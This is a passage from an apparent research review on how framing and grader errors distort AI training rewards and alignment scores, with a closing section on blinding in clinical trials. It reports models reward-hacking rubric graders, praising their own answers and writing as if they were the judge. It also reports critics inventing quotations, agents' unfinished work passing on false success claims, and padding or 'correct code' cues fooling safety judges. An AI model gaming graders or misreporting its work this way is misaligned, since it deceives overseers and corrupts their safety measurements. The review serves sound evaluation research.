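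During training, the researchers tracked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The whole panel rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end, which is evidence that training increasingly rewarded the grader's errors. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The 39% can't be compared with the 10.3%, which is a share of all verdicts, not just new credits.

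With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected only 15–21% of new credits in medicine, and the share did not grow. The kinds of error, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, also stayed much the same. Training seems to have made GPT-4o-mini's existing mistakes more frequent.

Using a better grader did not fix the problems with the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to those from the original model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality instead, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubric acted as an emphasis frame, drawing the panel's attention away from false statements and toward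 what the answers included.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a known bias into the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the favored feature, otherwise 0)

A training experiment has the same form as the best-of-n example. Qwen3-4B was trained on medical questions and tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. It scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with no bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for praising its own answer. A bonus for a warm tone lowered the score less, to 43.2.

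The model began exploiting the tone bonus after about 68 training steps and the self-praise bonus after about 460. Across the experiments, it tended to find a bonus sooner when the favored feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus, it never exploited the bonus. These biases were artificial, so the results don't indicate how large the biases of real graders are.

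In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models trained on rubric scores began to claim that their answers were correct or met the rubric, even though the researchers had not planted a bonus for self-praise. The researchers regraded the answers containing such claims with a new judge that was told not to reward the claims alone. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, although the new judge may also have been stricter in other ways.

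### Why a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit

Training can reward a flaw only if the model sometimes produces the relevant text and the grader sometimes accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiplied the two rates:

exposure = share of responses with the pattern × share of these that the grader wrongly accepts

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems against several graders. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit a flaw, it always started with the flaw that had the highest exposure. The flaw that the grader accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

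A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. Of two closely related graders, one was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and the other 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one, because the more accurate grader accepted certain kinds of empty answer far more often. Standard accuracy tests miss this problem because ordinary test answers rarely include such empty answers.

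The model exploited graders only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and a wrongly accepted one stands out from the rest. The researchers had also taught it the patterns beforehand, because it almost never produced them naturally. Without this teaching, it did not exploit the graders at all in 300 training steps.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of graders, then had three frontier models score the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive grader, scored on average only 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each setting. Graders that agreed more with the frontier models did not reliably train better models. On one set of medical tasks, Qwen3-8B reached 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as its grader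 and 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-OSS-20B agreed more with the frontier models. Training with very weak graders sometimes made a model worse.

These results are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues. Both studies use a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt, so a grader that is equally lenient toward all of them does little harm. The grader does harm when it favors a feature that only some of the responses have, particularly one that the model being trained can easily add.

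Penalizing one such feature can push training toward another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

### Computer-use graders that accept unfinished work

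Developers also train agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, and these agents report on their own progress as they work. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as graders of such agents. People had labeled 1,019 recorded attempts, 43% of them as successful. The graders saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots, but had no tools.

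Every grader's most common error was accepting an unfinished task. Such errors made up two-thirds of all errors, and wrong passes outnumbered wrong fails by three to one. The table shows four of the graders. The hard set consists of 284 attempts that are difficult to judge, including many failures whose records look like successes.

| Grader | Successes failed | Failures passed | Failures passed, hard set |
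|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 11% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 13% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.2% | 54% | 98% |

The three-to-one ratio makes the best graders look more lenient than they are, because the test contained more failures than successes, so graders had more chances to pass bad work than to fail good work. Claude Opus 4.8 was only slightly more likely to pass a failure than to fail a success, and the reverse was true of Claude Haiku 4.5. Many of the cheaper models were much more lenient. Cost matters because training may require millions of verdicts, and grading the 1,019 attempts once with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100.

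Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%. But removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, so the text contained useful evidence as well as misleading claims. Removing the reasoning but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing only the agent's final claim of success would test the explanation more directly.

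The expert notes usually did more damage when they falsely claimed failure, but agents mostly claim success. Combining graders helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among the top three was about one percentage point more accurate than the best grader alone.

### One advocate or two

An agent that reports on its own work has a stake in the grade, and the grader sees only that agent's account. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a remedy, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

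*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early debate experiments, whose results depended on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and debate helped weaker judges find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including math, coding and logic. They found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no private information.

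*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in both experiments were less accurate with a single advocate than with a debate when the researchers assigned the advocate the wrong answer half the time. This design makes persuasive advocates look bad, because a judge who always believed the advocate would be right only half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that fits this pattern, in which judges agreed more often with stronger advocates and became less accurate. If the advocate chooses its own answer, a judge who always agrees is as accurate as the advocate, and the advocate may be very accurate.

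In two later experiments, people gave their opinion before and after reading the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the advocate or as both debaters.

| Human judges' accuracy | Before → after a debate | Before → after a single advocate |
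|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Scientific and technical developments | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The second comparison is weaker than it looks because Carro and colleagues' two groups started 10 points apart, and their percentages imply only about 92 judges in one and 80 in the other. The 9-point difference between the groups' final accuracies could be due to chance, though the debate group's improvement is unlikely to be.

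Reading the debates helped language-model judges less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

### When an opposing case cancels a frame

A simple model helps explain these mixed results. Let e be the strength of the evidence for the correct answer, and let f be how far each side's presentation sways the judge beyond the evidence. In the form of the Bradley–Terry formula,

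P(correct verdict) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = evidence + f(correct side) − f(wrong side)

With evidence of 1 and no advocates, the judge is right 73% of the time. A single advocate with a persuasive effect of 1.5 raises this to 92% when it defends the correct answer and lowers it to 38% when it defends the wrong one. If the advocate defends the correct answer half the time, the judge is right 65% of the time on average, so it would do better without the advocate.

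When two advocates are equally persuasive, their effects cancel out and accuracy returns to 73%. Debate can improve on this only if an advocate points out something the judge can check, which strengthens the evidence itself. If the wrong side's persuasive effect is 1.5 greater than the correct side's, accuracy falls to 38% again.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) provide evidence on what makes an opposing case useful. A stronger model proposed and defended an answer to a coding or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had checked the answer itself.

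| Stronger model and judge | Gain from adding a critic, points | Judge checked the answer: one advocate → with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

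The critic helped in the three pairs where it recognized correct answers better than the judge did and the judge kept checking. The critic might, for example, give the judge an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge often summarized the disagreement instead of investigating it. Five pairs are too few to show which condition matters more. The gain for the Qwen3.5-122B pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

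Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, and a model in training would exploit a judge that accepts them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, and one independent critique worked as well as a full debate.

Carro and colleagues found signs that the wrong side can be more persuasive. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate as a panel, a lone member with the right answer changed its answer more often than a lone member with the wrong answer did. The pattern reversed when the panel included different models.

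### Training a model against a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve math problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, they also trained the model to act as a critic, which earned more reward the lower the judge's confidence in the solution. They used the correct answers to measure accuracy but not to train the model.

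Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge or the critic, doing so in about 90% of solutions a third of the way through training and in almost all of them later. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Requiring numbered steps did not help. Having the judge compare two solutions did not help either, and the model learned to exploit the judge even faster, which counts against the idea that comparing responses is generally safer than scoring them one at a time.

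With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the real answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The steadier accuracy may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward still came from winning.

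When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in capital letters, and the judge often believed it. When the first side was allowed to reply, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the trained model became nearly as accurate as it did with the normal judge and a single critique. The replies were no more restrained than the critiques, and used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

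## How much framing can inflate a measured alignment score

No study appears to have measured how much framing inflates a published alignment score. But researchers have measured how framing changes graders' error rates, and simple arithmetic converts those changes into a change in the score. The size of that change depends heavily on the grader, the cue and how many responses are actually unsafe.

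### From error rates to a score

Let p be the share of a model's responses that are truly unsafe. The grader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of unsafe responses that it flags, and its false-alarm rate, F, is the share of safe responses that it flags. (Leniency is therefore 1 − Se, and severity is F.) Then

measured unsafe share = p·Se + (1 − p)·F

and measured alignment is 1 minus this share. If framing lowers Se by dSe and F by dF,

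rise in measured alignment = p·dSe + (1 − p)·dF

Suppose 200 of a model's 1,000 responses are unsafe, and framing lowers the grader's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 and its false-alarm rate from 0.05 to 0.03.

| | Neutral prompt | With framing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged (of 200) | 160 | 120 |
| Safe responses flagged (of 800) | 40 | 24 |
| All responses flagged | 200 | 144 |
| Measured alignment | 80.0% | 85.6% |

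Framing raises the score by 5.6 points with no change in the model. The neutral score equals the true one only because the grader's 40 misses and 40 false alarms happen to cancel out. With framing, the grader makes 80 misses and 24 false alarms.

A higher score can also be more accurate. If only 20 of the 1,000 responses were unsafe, the true score would be 98%, and the same framing would raise the measured score from 93.5% to 95.9%, mostly because the grader would raise fewer false alarms. The grader would also miss eight unsafe responses instead of four, but misses hardly affect the score when unsafe responses are rare. Even if sensitivity fell from 0.80 to zero, that change alone would raise the score by only 1.6 points.

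### How style affects safety judges

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates that can be used in this formula. The researchers took 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person labeled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels and agreed with at least 99% of them, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful. The researchers tested four open models built for safety grading, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows the results for stories, and its last column applies the formula to a model that gives unsafe responses 20% of the time.

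| Judge | Unsafe responses missed: original → story | Safe responses flagged: original → story | Change in measured alignment, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | +11.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | +8.8 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | +6.8 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | −5.2 |

The same change of style made three judges more lenient and one more severe, so it could raise or lower a score depending on the judge. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain because a single response accounts for 2%. More than half of the HarmBench classifier's 11.2 points comes from four safe responses it stopped flagging. The 12 additional unsafe responses it missed are harder to attribute to chance.

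Deliberate manipulation had a much larger effect. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each response, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original responses, flagged none of them. For the model with 20% unsafe responses, measured alignment would rise from 70.8% to 100%. Adding a request to rate the response as safe had almost no effect on three of the judges. The HarmBench classifier missed no more unsafe responses but flagged four fewer safe ones, which would raise measured alignment by 6.4 points.

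### The range of measured shifts

The next table shows the same calculation for other cues. The figures are percentage-point changes in measured alignment, and each range shows the variation between judges or, for the expert notes, between datasets.

| Cue | 5% of responses unsafe | 20% of responses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| News style | −3.8 to +2.5 | −3.2 to +4.0 |
| Bullet points | −0.1 to +5.8 | −0.4 to +5.2 |
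| Story style | −5.8 to +8.8 | −5.2 to +11.2 |
| Stated consequences for the graded model | −1.1 to +3.7 | −0.1 to +3.5 |
| "Correct code" comment in a program | +7.7 to +33.9 | +8.4 to +32.5 |
| False expert note claiming success | +0.2 to +1.4 | +0.8 to +5.8 |
| False expert note claiming failure | −55 to −19 | −46 to −16 |

The figures for stated consequences come from the openly harmful and clearly safe HarmBench responses in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. The figures for the "correct code" comment come from Python programs that Moon and colleagues tested, with wrong programs standing in for unsafe responses. The expert-note figures use flip rates from Brown and colleagues. They are calculated for a hypothetical grader with an initial sensitivity of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.05, and include only harmful flips.

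A direct claim about the right verdict can move the score by dozens of points, while style and stated consequences move it by at most about 11 in either direction. The larger shifts were measured in tests of whether work was correct or complete, and the effect may be different in safety grading. Llama-3.1-70B's scores rose the most, but it had been failing half of the correct programs, so it had plenty of room to become more lenient.

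All these figures assume that every response carries the cue. If only a third did, the effect would be about a third as large.

Grader errors can also make a model look less safe than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. Four open models gave these responses to harmful requests, many of which were disguised to get around the models' safeguards.

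One of the attacks sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, this attack would have a 63% chance of appearing to succeed against a model that never gave a harmful response. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

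Human reviewers in this study checked only responses that the judge had flagged, so they could not find harmful responses it had missed. The correction could therefore only make the models look safer. It also doesn't show how much of the judge's error comes from framing, because it covers errors from any cause.

### Correcting a score for grader error

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect screening tests. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 that works backward from the measured share to the true one:

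p = (measured unsafe share − F) / (Se − F)

For the framed grader in the worked example, this gives (0.144 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.20, the true share. To find Se and F, the developer needs people to label a calibration set, which is a sample of responses that the grader also scores.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied this correction to language-model judges and added a confidence interval that allows for errors in estimating Se and F. The paper tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in all six models' win rates.

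The corrected rates were not very precise, with 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide. If people label 100 unsafe and 100 safe responses, the same method gives an interval of about 6 points either way for the neutral grader in the worked example, which is about as large as the framing effect. In the Chatbot Arena tests, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to estimate the win rate better than the human labels alone.

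Researchers have since used the correction in other evaluations. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones in a labeled sample. The researchers used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes the same rates applied to those pairs.

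The correction can also fail. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Whatever the error rates are, a measured share of zero can't give a corrected share above zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had too few labels of one kind. On one dataset, the false-alarm rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

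In the same study, people labeled the calibration set on a form that displayed the judge's verdict, which could anchor their labels to the judge's errors. If reviewers in the worked example accepted a quarter of the framed grader's mistakes, they would count 186 unsafe responses instead of 200, and the "corrected" score would be 81.4% instead of the true 80%.

### When the calibration set has different framing

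The correction remains valid even if the calibration set and the evaluation contain different shares of unsafe responses. But Lee and colleagues assume that the judge has the same error rates on both, because developers usually use the same judge and prompt. Framing can make those rates differ even when the judge and instructions are identical. For example, the calibration set might contain bare responses, while the evaluation contains agents' records that include a confident summary or an earlier reviewer's score.

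If the developer in the worked example measured Se and F under the neutral prompt but graded the model under the framed one, the correction would give

(0.144 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.125

The corrected score would be 87.5%, further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 85.6%. The formula divides the framing effect by Se − F, so a shift of 5.6 points becomes an error of 7.5 points. With a weaker judge whose Se − F was 0.3, the same shift would become an error of almost 19 points.

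Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also tests a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and gives the judge less weight when it is inaccurate:

estimate = human score on the calibration set + λ × (judge's score on the evaluation − judge's score on the calibration set)

In the worked example, if the calibration responses come from the same model, the value of λ that minimizes random error is about 0.75. The estimate is 80 + 0.75 × (85.6 − 80.0), or 84.2%. The method reduces the framing effect but doesn't remove it. To remove it, people would have to label responses that the judge graded with the same cues as in the evaluation.

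### Scores and rankings

If framing affects every model equally, it can change all the scores without changing the ranking. Suppose 20% of the first model's responses are unsafe, compared with 15% of a second model's. The neutral grader gives the first model 80.0% and the second 83.8%, while the framed grader gives them 85.6% and 88.5%. Framing shrinks the second model's lead from 3.8 points to 2.9 (the true lead is 5). As long as the grader flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, the order stays the same, apart from random error. However, framing can still change whether a model meets a fixed pass mark. If the developer required 85%, both models would fail under the neutral prompt and pass under the framed one.

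The ranking can change if only one model's style makes the grader lenient. If that is the first model, it scores 85.6%, above the safer second model's 83.8%.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this kind of advantage with 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families, all of which now have successors. The judges chose the safer of two responses to requests about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. The researchers then put the same sentence, an apology saying that a chatbot could not answer, before every response from one of the models. They left the original response intact, so any harmful content was still there.

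Adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by more than 2 percentage points with nine of the 11 judges. The win rate rose by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 10 with Claude 3 Haiku, but fell by 8 with Command R. With GPT-4 Turbo, a model that won 45% of comparisons without the apology could win about 60% with it. Adding a fake source left the win rate unchanged or lowered it by up to 8 points, and making the responses longer changed it by less than 2.5 points.

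The effect looked much larger when the judges compared each response with a copy of itself that had the apology added. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the apology reached 97 on a scale from −100 to 100, where zero means no preference. But this test exaggerates how much the apology matters in practice, because the two responses differ in no other way. The win rates are closer to what happens in a real evaluation. Neither test measures Se or F, so the results can't go into the formula.

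Other differences between models can also change a judge's error rates. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was right about as few as 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to undisguised requests and up to 58% of the larger Gemma model's. (The researchers had balanced the sample, so guessing would give 50%.)

Correcting two models' scores with a single set of error rates can make such a problem worse. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate on biology questions, according to the key.

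| Method | Gemma 3's lead, Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 3's lead, Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen. For Mistral Large, sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate was only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Estimating the error rates separately for each model made the correction too uncertain to be useful, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points for Mistral Large. Prediction-powered inference identified the right winner but overstated its lead. A framing cue that appeared mainly in one model's answers could create a similar difference in error rates, though Fiedler did not investigate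 framing.

### Replacing the judge

Replacing the judge also changes the error rates, even when the model under evaluation stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, gave fixed responses from four datasets to Qwen3 judges of four sizes and to four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Only two of the 18 single-step upgrades they tested produced reliable gains in accuracy, both from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to its 4-billion-parameter version. No judge was the most accurate on all four datasets.

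Yang and colleagues found that stronger judges were less biased on the one dataset where they tested this. Reversing the order of two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts and 12–15% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts. Adding harmless padding changed 55% of the Qwen3 judge's verdicts and roughly 13% of the MiniMax judges'. The study measured how often the judges were right, not how the evaluated models' scores changed, so we can't estimate inflation from its results.

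Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how scores for machine-learning research proposals changed between successive versions of three open judges. They recorded how many of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | Lower by 0.11 (could be chance) | 39% |
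| Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 | Higher by 0.45 | 59% |

Some of the turnover may be random, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. But the new version of Mistral failed more seriously, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it still wrote a different, specific assessment of each. Rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in its scores, and the problem did not appear when it reviewed code.

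The formula applies the same change in Se and F to all submissions, so it can't account for this much reordering. Zhang and Yang likewise found that converting the old scores to the new scale corrected the average but hardly reduced the differences for individual proposals. Giving both versions of the Qwen and Gemma judges the same facts about each proposal didn't close the gap either, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a difference in subject knowledge. A developer who grades this year's model with a new judge therefore can't safely compare the result with last year's score unless the new judge also regrades last year's responses.

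### Graders in published alignment evaluations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two open tools for alignment evaluations. In one of them, Petri, an "auditor" model simulates users and situations for the model under evaluation, and a judge then scores the transcripts for misaligned behavior. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment for every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops Petri.

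The judge in such an evaluation reads a whole transcript, including the model's apologies, its tone and any account it gives of its own actions. These can influence the judge in the ways the experiments show, but a developer can't simply remove them because they are also part of the behavior the judge has to assess.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each score every transcript independently. Using judges from three companies reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences, but it doesn't remove errors that all three share. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly meaningful relative to one another, because their absolute values depend on how many scenarios give a model the opportunity to misbehave. A framing effect shared by all three judges would be another reason to be cautious about the absolute values.

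The second tool, Bloom, generates many scenarios to test for one behavior. In the published results for 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 both wrote the scenarios and scored the transcripts from 0 to 10 for the presence of the behavior. The reported rate is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

Anthropic checked Bloom's judges against people by hand-labeling 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviors. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. This is useful evidence that Opus 4.1 ranks transcripts roughly correctly, but a rank correlation doesn't measure inflation. If every score were one point lower, the correlation would be the same, but transcripts that had scored 7 would no longer count toward the reported rate. However, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.1 agreed particularly well with people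 at the extremes of the scale, where such a shift is less likely to matter.

Anthropic also varied Bloom's settings, such as conversation length and the judge's reasoning effort. The absolute results changed, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. In a test of whether models favor themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias of four models under every setting. These stable rankings are consistent with errors that affect all models similarly, although Anthropic did not test misleading cues.

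Another check is to score the same responses with a second grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares how Claude and GPT-5 grade whether a model treats opposing political views even-handedly. They disagreed on some pairs of responses, and Anthropic suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether both sides received answers of comparable substance and quality. Such disagreement shows that the score depends on the grader, but it doesn't show which grader is right.

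Human reviewers also read the transcripts that Petri's judges flag as most concerning, as Anthropic described when it released the tool in 2025. In a later study that used Petri to look for harmful behavior by agents, Anthropic's researchers reviewed transcripts by hand before presenting cases. This is a sensible way to find and confirm misbehavior, but it would be a poor way to correct a score. If people in the worked example reviewed only the 144 responses that the framed grader had flagged, they would dismiss the 24 false alarms but would not find the 80 misses. Measured alignment would rise from 85.6% to 88.0%, further from the true 80%.

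## What blinding has achieved in clinical trials, diagnosis and forensic science

Correcting a score for grader error requires many human labels, and the correction can make the score less accurate if framing has changed the error rates. Blinding tries to prevent the error by withholding from the assessor any information that could sway the verdict without being evidence for it. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that no analysis can reliably correct for a lack of blinding.

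### Whom a trial can blind

A typical clinical trial assigns patients at random to a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo. Patients who know which one they received may expect to improve and report that they have. Doctors who know may give one group extra care. Outcome assessors, who decide whether a wound has healed or how depressed a patient is, may see the result they hope for. A trial can blind any of these people, so the common label "double-blind" is ambiguous.

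The outcome assessor is the closest match to a model grader, because an assessor only judges the outcome, while patients and doctors can also affect it. Assessors are also usually the easiest to blind. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, but a colleague can often read the X-ray without knowing.

### Blinded and unblinded assessors in the same trial

In a few trials, blinded and unblinded assessors have judged the same outcome in the same patients. This design is close to the fixed-submission test, except that the two verdicts usually come from different people. The Danish researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues reviewed such trials in three papers between 2012 and 2014.

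The first, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, covered 21 trials with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes. For each trial, they calculated the treatment's odds ratio, which is the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. They did this once for each kind of assessor and compared the results:

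ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors / odds ratio from blinded assessors

A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessors made the treatment look better than the blinded ones did. Suppose blinded assessors find that 40 of 100 treated patients and 50 of 100 untreated patients have not healed. The odds ratio is (40/60) / (50/50), or 0.67. If unblinded assessors count 30 failures among the treated patients and the same 50 among the untreated, their odds ratio is 0.43. Dividing the second odds ratio by the first gives 0.64.

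That was also the average in the review, so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The table adds estimates for the other kinds of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016) reports the estimate for scales, and the last two rows come from Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*.

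| Outcome | Measure | Unblinded compared with blinded (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Score on a scale | Difference in treatment effect, standard deviations | −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06) |
| Time to an event, seven standard trials | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |
| Time to an event, four unusual trials | Ratio of hazard ratios | 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82) |

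A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event, such as a relapse, happens in two groups. In the first three rows, unblinded assessors favored the new treatment. The four unusual trials compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form. Unblinded assessors in these trials favored the intravenous form, presumably because they expected it to work better. Pooling all eleven time-to-event trials gives 0.88, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.12, which could be mistaken for little or no bias.

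In the trials with yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures among treated patients than blinded assessors did, and 18% fewer among control patients. They were lenient toward both groups, but more so toward treated patients, which biased the comparison between treatments. Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated that reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed this bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so a high rate of agreement between two graders doesn't rule out a serious bias in one of them.

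Some of the difference may have causes other than blinding. In some trials, one assessor examined the patient while the other looked at photographs, and all 21 trials had at least one problem of this kind. The results also ranged from a ratio of 0.02 in one trial to 14.4 in another. The researchers therefore advise against using their average as a correction factor.

### The MetaBLIND study

A much larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no average effect of blinding. The study, known as MetaBLIND, compared separate blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. It used 142 meta-analyses, each of which pools several trials that address one medical question. For subjective outcomes judged by an assessor, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials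 from 46 meta-analyses.

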